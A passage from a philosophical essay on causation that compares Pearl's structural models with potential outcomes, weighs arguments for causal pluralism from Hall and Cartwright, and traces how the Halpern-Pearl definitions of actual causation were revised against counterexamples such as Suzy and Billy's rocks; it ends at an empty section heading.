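The psychologist Keith Markus argues in *Causal effects and counterfactual conditionals* (2021) that Pearl's comparisons establish only a weak kind of equivalence. Pearl takes notation from a rival theory, gives it a meaning within his own, and shows that the result agrees with his own theory. This proves that Pearl's theory can be written in two ways, but the same symbols may have a different meaning in the rival theory. Markus also writes that such a comparison builds in the limitations of structural models.

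On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A happens. Galles and Pearl found that the axioms of effectiveness and composition hold in Lewis's theory too, so for models without feedback Pearl's theory adds no further restrictions. Despite sharing these axioms, the two theories differ in meaning, because Lewis explains causation through similarity between worlds and Pearl explains it through equations that people can replace one at a time.

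Markus thinks the same is true of potential outcomes. Weinberger (2022), in *Comparing Rubin and Pearl's causal modelling frameworks*, agrees with him about Lewis and accepts that Pearl has not proved the stronger equivalence, but rejects Markus's arguments against it. Markus compares a model in one framework with its counterpart in the other and finds that they differ. Weinberger replies that we should ask whether each framework has some model for every situation the other can describe.

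In one of Markus's examples, a structural model that shows no hidden common cause of two variables rules one out, while the corresponding potential-outcome model can leave open whether one exists. Weinberger answers that the structural modeller can instead use a model with a two-headed arrow, which marks a possible hidden common cause. He concedes that the arrow doesn't show whether the modeller believes in the hidden cause or is unsure, and that potential outcomes may have an advantage here.

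Markus also points out that Pearl's counterfactuals are always relative to a model, so anyone who adopts a false model must accept false counterfactuals. A potential outcome, by contrast, refers directly to how a person would respond. Weinberger replies that there is also a correct structural model of that person. This seems right, because a false model is a fault in the user's beliefs, not a limit on what the framework can express.

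The dispute over consistency is harder to settle this way. Suppose a voluntary job programme helps the people who join, but the same people might resent being forced to join and gain nothing. Pearl responds that we should then reject any model that implies the programme would still help them if they were forced. But a researcher who studied only volunteers may have no view about forced participants, and a structural model with "job programme" as a variable requires one. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele therefore prefers to treat consistency as an empirical assumption to check in each study rather than as an axiom.

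Weinberger takes this to be a disagreement about method. Pearl's followers want general models that serve many purposes, while users of potential outcomes want to assume only what a particular study needs. Each side can express what the other says, because users of potential outcomes can add consistency whenever they accept it. This makes the frameworks equivalent in a reasonable sense, but not notational variants, because one has to add consistency as an assumption.

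Gorbach and colleagues give examples of the practical differences. In one forestry example, the volumes of four neighbouring trees are related in a way that no directed acyclic graph over the four can reproduce. A user of potential outcomes can adjust for all four volumes without saying how they are related, but a user of graphs has to combine them into one node or use a more complicated kind of graph.

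Graphs are more useful when adjusting for a variable would introduce bias. Suppose researchers study whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes, and include only mothers without diabetes. A mother's social circumstances may affect both her own diabetes and premature birth, and her genes may affect both her own diabetes and her child's. Selecting mothers by their diabetes then creates a misleading link between premature birth and the child's diabetes. A graph shows this problem, but someone following the usual advice to adjust for whatever precedes treatment could miss it. In an extreme numerical example with the same structure, adjustment shrinks an effect of 0.16 to 0.06. We would expect such differences between two good notations for one subject, so they do not count against Pearl.

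### How close this comes to computability

Turning potential outcomes into structural equations requires accepting two principles, composition and reversibility, whereas turning a Turing machine into a set of recursive equations requires no extra principle. Someone can understand potential outcomes and still doubt these principles. So in their most general form, potential-outcome models and structural models are not notational variants, though they come very close to it for researchers who accept both principles.

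Those researchers consider the agreement more impressive in one way than the agreement about computability, because it also covers which conclusions follow from which premises.

The other difference is that new definitions of computability kept matching the old ones, but new causal formalisms often drop an assumption the older ones made, so there is less reason to expect the next one to match. Generalised structural equation models, for instance, let an intervention have several possible results or none. Ibeling and Icard note that these models and potential-outcome models can each express things the other cannot. *Counterfactual spaces* (2026) starts from ordinary probability theory, with a separate component for each possible world, and assumes very little about how the data arise.

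## Second view: there are several concepts of causation

Someone can accept that potential outcomes and structural models are nearly interchangeable and still think that both leave out part of what people mean by "cause". Causal pluralists hold that causation is in some respect more than one thing. In *Pluralism in the Philosophy of Causation*, De Vreese (2006) separates three claims that participants in the debate tend to conflate.

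- **Conceptual pluralism:** people use more than one concept when they call something a cause.
- **Metaphysical pluralism:** the world contains more than one kind of causal relation, whatever concepts people have.
- **Methodological pluralism:** scientists need more than one approach to causation, either in different fields or within one field.

Philosophers accept these claims in various combinations. Phil Dowe thinks that the physical world contains a single causal relation, which he describes in terms of conserved quantities such as energy, but he admits that people also use looser concepts that cover prevention and omission. Jon Williamson thinks that causation is a matter of rational belief and that we have one concept of it but several kinds of evidence for it. Suárez (2023), in *Quiet Causation and its Many Uses in Science*, takes nearly the opposite position. He finds four types of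 cause at work in physics and biology, and argues that scientists discover them all in roughly the same way, by intervening and seeing what changes. An argument for one kind of pluralism may therefore not support the others. The claim that rival formalisms capture different concepts depends on conceptual pluralism.

### Dependence and production

The best-known argument for this view is in the philosopher Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*. Hall argues that one event can cause another in two senses. A later event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without the earlier one. An earlier event produces a later one if it helps to bring the later one about. Usually both relations hold. If someone throws a rock at a window and nobody else is around, the throw produces the breaking, and the window would not have broken without the throw. Hall uses two kinds of unusual case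 to show that each relation can hold without the other.

In cases of preemption, there is production without dependence. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw plainly caused the shattering, although Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later without it. The exact time and manner of the shattering might still depend on Suzy's throw, so Hall uses a case from Stephen Yablo that removes this dependence. Billy's rock now carries a computer and an engine, and it will make the bottle shatter at exactly the same time and in exactly the same way if Suzy's rock strays at all. Her throw is perfect, so Billy's rock never intervenes. Suzy's throw still breaks the bottle, even though it makes no difference to when or how the bottle shatters.

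Cases of double prevention involve dependence without production. Suzy is flying a bomber and Billy is escorting her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs her target as planned. Without Billy's shot, the bombing would not have happened. But the fight takes place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never learns of it, and no physical process runs from it to her plane.

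People disagree about whether Billy's shot caused the bombing, so Hall instead starts his argument from five principles that all seem true of causation.

- **Dependence.** If an event would not have happened without another, separate event, the other event is a cause of it.
- **Omissions.** Something's failure to happen can be a cause or an effect.
- **Transitivity.** If A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C.
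- **Locality.** An unbroken chain of intermediate causes runs through space and time from a cause to its effect.
- **Intrinsicness.** Whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on its surroundings.

Locality and Intrinsicness explain why Suzy's throw counts as a cause of the shattering. Her rock follows a continuous path to the bottle, and the same throw would have been a cause if Billy had stayed at home. Transitivity helps with simpler cases of preemption, in which the effect depends on an intermediate event that depends on the cause.

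Dependence conflicts with all three. It makes Billy's shot a cause of the bombing, which violates Locality because no chain of events connects the two. Omissions, such as the enemy's failure to approach, aim and fire, may not fill the gap. Suzy might have swerved if the enemy had attacked, so those omissions need not lie anywhere near the route she actually flew.

To see the conflict with Intrinsicness, suppose the enemy pilot was waiting for orders by radio. The bombing depends on Billy's shot if the base would have ordered an attack on Suzy, but not if it would have called the pilot home. Because Billy shoots first, the base sends no orders in either case, so everything from his shot to the bombing can be exactly alike. Whether the shot is a cause then depends on the intentions of people at the base, who took no part in the bombing.

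The conflict with Transitivity is the easiest to see. If the enemy pilot's alarm clock had not rung that morning, he would not have been flying, and Billy would not have shot him down. By Dependence, the ringing caused Billy's shot, and the shot caused the bombing. By Transitivity, the ringing then caused the bombing, even though it only created a danger that Billy later removed.

The Omissions principle leads to the same three conflicts, because it would make the enemy's absence a cause of the bombing. So no single relation can satisfy all five principles. Hall keeps all five by dividing them between two concepts of causation. Dependence and Omissions are true of dependence, while Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production.

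The cases are good evidence that no single relation does everything people expect of causation, but weaker evidence that there are exactly two concepts. Hall concedes that the principles might divide in some messier way, and describes a case that fits neither concept. Suppose a second escort would have shot down the enemy if Billy had not. The bombing no longer depends on Billy's shot, and the shot still does not produce it, but many people would give Billy some of the credit. De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, approve of Hall's candour about this case. They contrast him with Dowe, who rejects other theories because they clash with intuitions about examples, but dismisses the intuitions that clash with his own theory.

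Hall leaves open whether dependence and production are two concepts of causation or two kinds of causation. He borrows a comparison from Tim Maudlin. A child's mother may be the woman who supplied the egg, the woman who carried the child or the woman who raised it, and it is unclear whether these are three concepts of a mother or three ways of being one. For Hall it is enough that dependence and production need different definitions.

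However, potential outcomes, structural models and Dawid's regimes all describe what changes when the treatment changes. They all represent dependence, so Hall's distinction does not separate them. Hall argues that dependence, not production, matters for rational decisions. Suppose all you want is for your team to win, and you know that it will win if you sit out and probably lose if you play. You can help produce a victory only by playing, but you should sit out. The drug trial also measured dependence. If a patient would have recovered with or without the drug, the drug's effect on that patient is zero, even if it cleared the infection before the immune system could. We therefore cannot tell from the average effect of 0.20 how many recoveries the drug produced.

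### Cartwright's many causal relations

In *Causation*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks there are far more than two concepts of causation. She reviews the main theories of causal laws and finds that each works for the examples its supporters favour but fails on examples favoured by supporters of other theories. For instance, theories that require a continuous physical process work for colliding objects but not for an economy in equilibrium, where cause and effect may be simultaneous.

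Cartwright thinks structural models have the same trouble, because they assume that one equation can be replaced without changing the others. Pearl illustrated this assumption with a circuit in which each connection has its own mechanism. Cartwright's counterexample is the carburettor, which mixes petrol and air for a car engine. The shape of its chamber helps determine how air pressure drives the airflow, how much petrol the airflow carries and how much comes out of a tube. Engineers design it this way to save space and material. Changing one of these relations requires redesigning the chamber, which changes the others.

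Cartwright starts instead from verbs more specific than "cause". For example, the pistons suck air into the carburettor, the low-pressure air sucks petrol out of a nozzle, and the throttle valve lets more air through. She calls these thick causal concepts, after Bernard Williams's account of ethical words such as "brutality" and "courage". Compressing something implies causing a change in it, but we cannot define compressing as causing plus a list of non-causal facts. On her view, the specific relations come first, and no interesting feature is common to them all.

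The verbs also carry information that an arrow in a causal graph leaves out. Anyone who knows that low pressure sucks the petrol out in a carburettor can see that widening its narrow passage to get more petrol and faster acceleration will probably backfire, because a wider passage reduces the drop in pressure. One of Pearl's examples has an arrow from a soil fumigant to the number of eelworms in a field. Cartwright points out that the fumigant might poison the young worms or smother their eggs, and the arrow is the same either way.

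This is better evidence for variety in the world than for variety in the meaning of "cause". Whales and wasps live very differently, but "animal" is not ambiguous. Cartwright would answer that animals have something in common and causal relations do not. A monist, who thinks there is only one concept of causation, can suggest that what causal relations have in common is that changing the cause would be a way of changing the effect. The carburettor example counts against the stronger claim that each causal relation can change separately, but not against the monist's weaker claim, since pressing the pedal does change the flow of petrol.

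Cartwright (2016), in *Loose Talk Kills*, gives a more practical reason for pluralism. "Cause" in ordinary use has no precise core, so scientists have to make it exact for each purpose, and each exact version has its own tests and supports its own conclusions. Establishing a claim in one sense and then using it in another is "inference by pun". Her main example is a social programme that a randomised trial shows to have worked in one place. To conclude that it will work somewhere else, one needs to know that the same causal law holds there and that the other factors affecting the result are distributed in the same way. The warning is sound, but this mistake does not require two concepts of causation, because "it worked there" and "it will work here" can use the same concept and still need different evidence.

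### Can obesity be a cause?

Epidemiologists also disagree about what can be a cause. Holland's slogan for the restrictive side was "no causation without manipulation". Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, applied this idea to studies that had found a strong effect of obesity on mortality, arguing that obesity is an ill-defined treatment and that the studies therefore violate consistency.

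An invented formula shows what is at stake. Let B be 1 for people who are obese and E be 1 for people who exercise, and suppose that the risk of dying within ten years is

0.04 + 0.03 × B − 0.02 × E.

An obese person who does not exercise has a risk of 0.07. The risk falls to 0.02 if the person becomes lean by exercising, but only to 0.04 if they become lean through a diet that affects only weight. "The risk if this person were lean" therefore has two values, but a potential outcome is supposed to have one.

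Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that the two routes differ in exercise as well as in obesity. The expression do(B = 0) refers to an ideal intervention that changes only obesity and what obesity affects. In the example, the risk under this intervention is 0.04, so the effect of obesity is 0.03, regardless of how anyone loses weight.

He also thinks that knowing such effects is useful even when nobody can carry out the ideal intervention. Governments can ban cigarette advertising, but they cannot directly stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it is a stable biological fact that helps them judge many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, no tax or school programme could reduce cancer by discouraging smoking. Doctors also measure blood pressure and discuss its effects without first saying how they would change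 it.

Hernán questions whether anyone can use the figure of 0.03. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, quote him asking what the point is of estimating an effect that is not well defined, since policymakers could not turn it into an effective intervention. In the example, we know the figure because the formula separates obesity from exercise. A study comparing obese people with lean ones would also have to separate obesity from exercise, and from everything else that affects both weight and survival.

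Vandenbroucke and his co-authors nevertheless oppose the restriction. They distinguish interventions that people can carry out from interventions that are possible in principle, and observe that what people can carry out changes over time. Researchers held that high cholesterol causes heart disease long before statins gave doctors an effective way to lower it. It would be strange to say that cholesterol became a cause only when statins were invented.

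For obesity, the disagreement looks like one about method. According to Vandenbroucke and colleagues, the restrictive side recommends well-specified interventions as a useful rule for epidemiologists, not as a universal account of causation. If surgeons developed an operation that removed fat and changed nothing else, it would lower the risk by 0.03 in the example, and both sides could accept that figure. They disagree about whether the question is clear enough to study before such an operation exists.

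Sex and race are harder cases. Pearl calls sex a cause because hormones and height respond to it, whether or not anyone could change it. The philosopher James Woodward, who defines causes in terms of possible interventions, argued in 2003 that "sex" can mean any of several variables, from a person's genes to an employer's beliefs about the person. An experimenter can change those beliefs by changing the name on a job application. Clark Glymour, whom De Vreese quotes, objected that on Woodward's view a person's genes are then not even a remote cause of how the employer treats them. No future operation would obviously settle this disagreement, so it is closer to a difference of concept.

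### Pearl's challenge to the pluralists

Pearl (2010) also replies to pluralism in general, in *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright concerning "Causal Pluralism"*, where he describes himself as a "mono-theist" about causation. He accepts that there are total, direct and indirect causes, necessary and sufficient ones, and actual and generic ones, but says he has seen all of them defined within structural causal models. He asks Cartwright for a single problem that structural models cannot handle, preferably with no more than ten variables, and asks her to state what someone assumes, what data they have and what they want to find out.

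The carburettor is not clearly such a problem. A modeller can add the shape of the chamber as a variable that appears in several equations. Changing the shape then changes several relations at once, as it does in the engine. The model also implies what would happen if one equation changed alone. Cartwright can doubt that there is any such fact about a real carburettor, but an engineer who wants to redesign the chamber does not need one. In *Loose Talk Kills*, Cartwright does not challenge Pearl's claim that his models can represent any familiar causal principle. She objects that his methods do not tell us when the principles found in one population will hold in another.

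Even if Pearl is right, a pluralist can still say that his framework contains several concepts. Carnap's two concepts of probability obey the same axioms, and nobody infers from this that they are one concept. Direct and total effects can have different values in the same model, as can the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions. Pearl's claim does count against the idea that people who use causation for different purposes need different formalisms, and that idea is the part of the second view that matters most for choosing between formalisms.

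### Evidence from causal judgments

Conceptual pluralism is partly a claim about how people think, so experiments can test it. Paul Henne argues in *One Concept of Causation* that recent experiments on causal judgment suggest that people have only one concept of causation, a counterfactual one.

*Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals* (Henne and O'Neill, 2022) studies double prevention, the natural test case for this view. The bombing depends on both Suzy's releasing the bomb and Billy's shot, but people are much surer that Suzy caused it than that Billy did. Hall explains this by saying that only Suzy produced the bombing. A monist has to explain the difference without mentioning production.

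In experiments on double prevention, people's judgments about what caused an outcome vary with when the events happened. Thanawala and Erb argued in 2024 that existing pluralist accounts do not explain this. *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios*, a commentary on their work, attributes the effect to counterfactual thinking. People may think of an event as more of a cause when they can more easily imagine it not happening. If this is easier for recent events, timing will affect judgments even when the outcome depends equally on every event. The same tendency might explain why Billy's shot seems less of a cause than Suzy's release of the bomb, if people think of the release first when they imagine how the bombing might not have happened.

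This kind of explanation weakens the argument from double prevention, because people's uncertainty about Billy would no longer suggest that they have a second concept. It explains preemption less well. People say without hesitation that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, although the bottle would still have broken if she hadn't thrown. To reach the right answer by counterfactual thinking, they would have to imagine a more complicated situation, such as one in which neither Suzy nor Billy throws, and they would need a reason to set aside Billy's throw and not Suzy's. Structural modellers have tried to supply that reason in their definitions of actual causation. Until an account like this works, production remains a good explanation of the judgment. Even if Henne is right about ordinary thought, scientists could still have reason to use more concepts than everyone else does.

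### Judging causal concepts by their purpose

In his 2003 theory, Woodward also uses a single basic concept, based on what would happen under interventions, to define direct, total and contributing causes. He rejects the view that causation is a cluster of criteria such as regularity, probability and physical connection. He argues that requiring a cause to meet every criterion would exclude many scientifically interesting cases, while requiring it to meet only most of them would make it impossible to say exactly what counts as a cause. De Vreese objects that any monist has to overrule some of our conflicting intuitions, and that Woodward gives no independent reason for overruling the ones he does.

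Woodward (2014), in *A Functional Account of Causation*, offers a standard that could supply the reason. He proposes to understand causation and causal reasoning through the purposes of causal thinking, rather than through metaphysics or by reconstructing intuitions. This resembles Carnap's approach to explication.

By that standard, a concept of dependence is clearly worth having, because people need it to choose between actions. A commander deciding whether to send an escort should care whether the bombing depends on one, not whether the escort would help produce it. A concept of production is useful too, because when we ask what led up to the bottle's shattering, we want to hear about Suzy's rock. Hall adds that an electron now and an electron a moment ago are the same particle only if the earlier state helped produce the later one, and that dependence alone is not enough.

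A functional account therefore supports pluralism wherever people have purposes that one concept cannot serve. It does not support Cartwright's more radical version unless each of her specific verbs serves a purpose that a general concept of cause, with a description of the mechanism, could not. It also makes it much less interesting to ask whether Billy's shot really caused the bombing. Once we know that the bombing depended on the shot and that no process connected them, we know all we need to decide what to do and to trace what happened. A court applying a law that uses the word "caused" would still have to decide which of the two relations the law requires.

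## Third view: the analysis of causation is unfinished

The three formalisms agree about the drug's average effect, but actual causation is much less settled. *Counterfactual spaces* calls a universal mathematical definition of actual causation elusive, although every existing framework precisely defines causation in general. Most researchers looking for a universal definition of actual causation work with structural causal models, so differences in notation cannot explain why they disagree.

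A shortage of facts can't explain it either. In their review of Joseph Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour describe the task as working out which events caused which when we know almost everything else. We know what happened and how each event can depend on the others. If the analysis of causation is unfinished, its definitions should be improving here.

### Suzy and Billy in equations

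Hall's simpler case of preemption, in which Suzy's rock reaches the bottle just before Billy's, is the standard test. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) gives the equations:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not, because hers gets there first. The single equation BS = ST or BT would also be true, but it is symmetric between the two children, so no definition could use it to tell them apart.

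| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, and BH stays at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under the but-for test, which lawyers use, something counts as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Suzy's throw fails this test, as the second row of the table shows.

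Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, relaxes the test. C is an actual cause of E if it meets three conditions:

1. C and E both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and change C, E does not happen.
3. No smaller part of C meets the first two conditions.

Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so her throw meets the first condition. It meets the second because, if we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and remove her throw, neither rock hits and the bottle stays whole. The third condition removes irrelevant extras, such as a sneeze added to the dropping of a lit cigarette, and a single throw has none. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause. Billy's is not, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and holding other variables at their actual values can't change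 that.

The situation that makes Suzy a cause is strange, because in it Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses. Halpern defends it by pointing to how we argue about the case. We say Suzy was the cause because her rock hit and Billy's did not, and holding BH at 0 preserves the fact about Billy's rock. This gives the counterfactual theorist a reason to set aside Billy's throw and not Suzy's.

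Researchers still rely on this reasoning. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) explains Suzy's case in the same way, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts the 2015 definition. The definition does not need structural equations. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) restates the second condition to require some true statement such that, if C had been false and that statement still true, E would have been false. This version can apply to Lewis's possible worlds.

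### How counterexamples changed the definition

Halpern and Pearl published the first version of their definition in 2001. It let people change other variables as well as hold them fixed. To test Suzy's throw, we could imagine that Billy does not throw, and the bottle then breaks only if she does. But the same test would count Billy's throw as a cause if we imagined that Suzy does not throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore also required that, with the supposed cause in place and the imagined changes still in force, the effect must happen even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because nothing breaks the bottle if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and BH returns to its actual value of 0.

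In 2003 Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 definition. A prisoner dies if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C, acting alone, fires another gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. A's loading plainly did not cause the death, but it is a cause under the 2001 definition, because the definition allows us to suppose that B shoots and C does not, and in that case the death depends on whether A loads the gun.

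The 2005 version blocks this by requiring the effect to still occur when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we imagine only that C does not shoot, B still does not shoot and the prisoner lives, so A's loading is not a cause.

More counterexamples followed. In one by Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and lights when at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. A seems irrelevant, since it matches neither of the others. But if B were at 1, the lamp would be on with A at 1 and off with A at 0, so A's position is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions.

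Livengood gives an even odder example. If 17 people vote for one candidate and two for another, the two losing votes are not causes of the result. But if there is also a third candidate who gets no votes, the two losing votes are causes of their opponent's victory on the 2001 and 2005 definitions. This is because we can imagine eight of the winner's supporters switching to the third candidate, making the count 9–2–8. One of the losing voters could then produce a tie by switching too.

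The 2015 definition avoids both results by forbidding imagined changes to anything except the supposed cause. We may hold switch B at −1 but not move it, and we may not change how the winner's supporters voted.

| Supposed cause | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Loading the gun that nobody fired | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
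| The switch that matched no other | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Lightning, when a match would also have started the fire | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

This looks like the progress the third view predicts, because each version kept the successes of the previous one and repaired some of its failures. Halpern also proves that all three versions agree about any single event that passes the but-for test, and that any part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under the other two. The last row of the table is harder to describe as a repair.

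### Lightning and a match

An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. If the fire needed both, each is a but-for cause and all three versions agree. Suppose instead that either would have been enough, so that

fire = lightning or match.

Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the lightning is a cause because we can imagine that nobody dropped a match, and the fire then depends on the lightning. The match is a cause for the same reason. Under the 2015 definition, we cannot imagine the match away when testing the lightning alone, and with the match there, removing the lightning changes nothing. Only removing both prevents the fire, so the pair is the cause, and the lightning and the match are each part of it.

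Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense, which would make the difference mostly one of labels. But the labels also depend on which variables we put in the model. Let "match alone" be 1 if there was a match and no lightning, and write

fire = lightning or match alone.

The forest burns in the same circumstances as before. But this equation has the structure of the rock-throwing case, with the lightning in Suzy's place. If we hold "match alone" at its actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is a cause by itself. Under all three versions, the arsonist's match is no longer even part of a cause.

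Halpern counts this dependence on our choice of variables as a feature, because the choice shows what we care about. That is reasonable for a scientist studying lightning, but in a trial it would let the arsonist's lawyer win an acquittal by choosing the variables.

The versions also disagree about two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and 80 is enough to kill the fish. On the 2015 definition, only A is a cause. On the earlier ones, B is a cause too, provided that A could have dumped an amount such as 50 kilograms, which would have killed the fish only when combined with B's 60. It is odd for B's status to depend on what A might have done, but Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributing cause, and he is not sure what the right answer is.

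### The same equations with different verdicts

A definition that uses only the equations must give the same answer for two stories with the same equations, but people sometimes judge such stories differently. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison Victim's coffee. A bodyguard has put in an antidote anyway, and Victim drinks the coffee and survives. Victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and both are true, so the story has the same structure as the forest fire. People readily blame the match for the fire, but most deny that the antidote saved Victim. Under the 2015 definition, the match and the antidote are each part of a cause.

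Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore proposed that an imagined situation should count only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what moral, legal and other norms require. The antidote counts as part of a cause only because of an imagined situation with poison and no antidote. Poisoning people is not normal, so we can disregard that situation. A forest with neither lightning nor an arsonist is normal, so the verdict on the fire does not change.

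Normality also helps when one story can be modelled in several ways. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. Most people deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. If the model has one variable for which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause under any of the three versions. If it has separate variables for "on the left track" and "on the right track", flipping the switch becomes a cause, because we can hold fixed that the train was not on the left track and imagine that the engineer did not flip the switch. The train would then be on neither track and would not arrive. We can reject this situation as abnormal, since a train normally goes where the switch sends it.

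But normality can also separate stories that people judge alike. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have proposed seven definitions of actual causation in seven papers, and the latest three include a condition similar to normality. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers 2026) tests this condition on two stories with the same equations. In one, a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and a supervisor would have fired if the trainee had not. In the other, a trainee surgeon saves a patient, and a supervisor would have operated if the trainee had not. It is natural to say that each trainee caused the outcome. On Andreas and Günther's latest definitions, only the assassin did, because a supervisor's readiness to kill violates a moral norm and a readiness to operate does not.

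Halpern and Hitchcock's condition seems to have the same problem. To show that the trainee surgeon saved the patient, we have to imagine that neither surgeon operates, which is less normal than what happened.

### Arguing from principles

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, argues that fitting definitions to examples will never produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. Beckers instead starts from the principle, which Pearl had also endorsed, that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Beckers gives six exact meanings for "sufficient" and two for "necessary", which combine into twelve definitions.

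One of the twelve is equivalent to the 2015 definition. Halpern had reached that definition by repairing an older one, and Beckers reached it from a principle, so their agreement resembles the agreement about computability. But the principle also led to eleven other definitions, and Beckers prefers one of those. Roughly, it requires that the cause, perhaps together with other facts, be enough to produce the effect along some route. It also requires that, if the cause is changed, nothing be enough to produce the effect along any part of that route. Suzy's throw is enough to shatter the bottle through her rock hitting it. Without her throw the bottle still shatters, but not by that route. To choose among the twelve, Beckers went back to examples, mostly Halpern and Pearl's, and relied mainly on their intuitions about them.

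Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, starts instead from the purpose of claims about actual causes. If you have the simplest causal model that fits your experiments but are not certain of it, you should also take seriously some models with fewer arrows, in which certain outcomes are a matter of chance. If you then learn that C caused E, you can discard any of these models in which no path leads from C to E. On the resulting definition, C is an actual cause of E if, in some suitably simplified model, E might have been different without C.

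In the rock-throwing case, we can remove the arrow from BH to BS. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits, and otherwise it may or may not shatter. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have stayed whole, so her throw is a cause. Every simplification we can make here cuts the path from Billy to the bottle, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

The 2025 definition agrees with the 2021 definition on every example in the earlier paper. Two arguments with different starting points have therefore produced nearly the same definition. This is some of the best evidence that the analysis is making progress, though it is weaker because both arguments have the same author. The definitions still differ in some cases. Suppose that Suzy does not throw and Billy breaks the bottle. If the model includes a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, the 2021 definition counts her failure to throw as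 a cause. Beckers calls this result undesirable and counts avoiding it as an improvement, so judgements about examples still matter in choosing between definitions.

Andreas and Günther's work contains another agreement. They present their definitions as belonging to three rival kinds:

- **Counterfactual:** suppose that C did not happen, and ask whether E would have failed to happen too.
- **Factual:** leave open whether C and E happened, then add C and ask whether E follows.
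- **Regularity:** ask whether C belongs to a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws, is sufficient for E.

Beckers proves that their latest definition, which they class as factual, is equivalent to one of their regularity definitions and also to a counterfactual one. The equivalence is weak evidence that any of the three is correct, because they share most of their conditions, and so Kleene's caution about variants of a single definition applies. But the proof shows that philosophers can disagree about what kind of thing causation is and still give the same verdict in every case.

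### Too few examples, and several purposes

In 2010 Clark Glymour and eight co-authors argued that intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases cannot fix a definition. In one of their examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay by the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first person votes differently, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so all five go on the round-up.

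Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, all five votes are causes of the round-up, including the three against it. Under the 2015 definition, only the first person's vote is a cause. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes are the causes, but all three definitions give this result only if we add variables that represent which part of the voting rule decided the outcome.

This is only one rule among many. Five people choosing between two options can vote in 32 ways, and a rule can assign either result to each, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules. Philosophers have intuitions about a handful of them, so a definition that fits every example so far could easily fail on the next.

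A small sample can be enough. Linguists work out the grammar of a language from a limited number of sentences, although speakers can form infinitely many. But this method works only where speakers' judgments are reasonably stable, and experts on causation have changed theirs. Beckers points out that Andreas and Günther first attributed the difference between the train case and backup cases like the assassin's to the structure of the equations, and later to norms. Both times, they cited their verdicts on these cases as evidence for their definitions.

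*Counterfactual spaces* cites the philosopher Fischer among those who favour several concepts of actual causation over a search for a single definition. Fischer asks what purpose the concept serves. If the purpose is to prevent outcomes like this one, there is little reason to single out Suzy, because anyone who wants to save the bottle has to stop both throws. If the purpose is to assign responsibility, whether to single her out depends on why we hold people responsible. Someone who punishes to deter has as much reason to punish Billy as Suzy, while someone who thinks people deserve punishment for the harm they actually do will want to know whose rock hit. These purposes call for different definitions, and better intuitions about the bottle would not reconcile them.

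### What would finish the analysis

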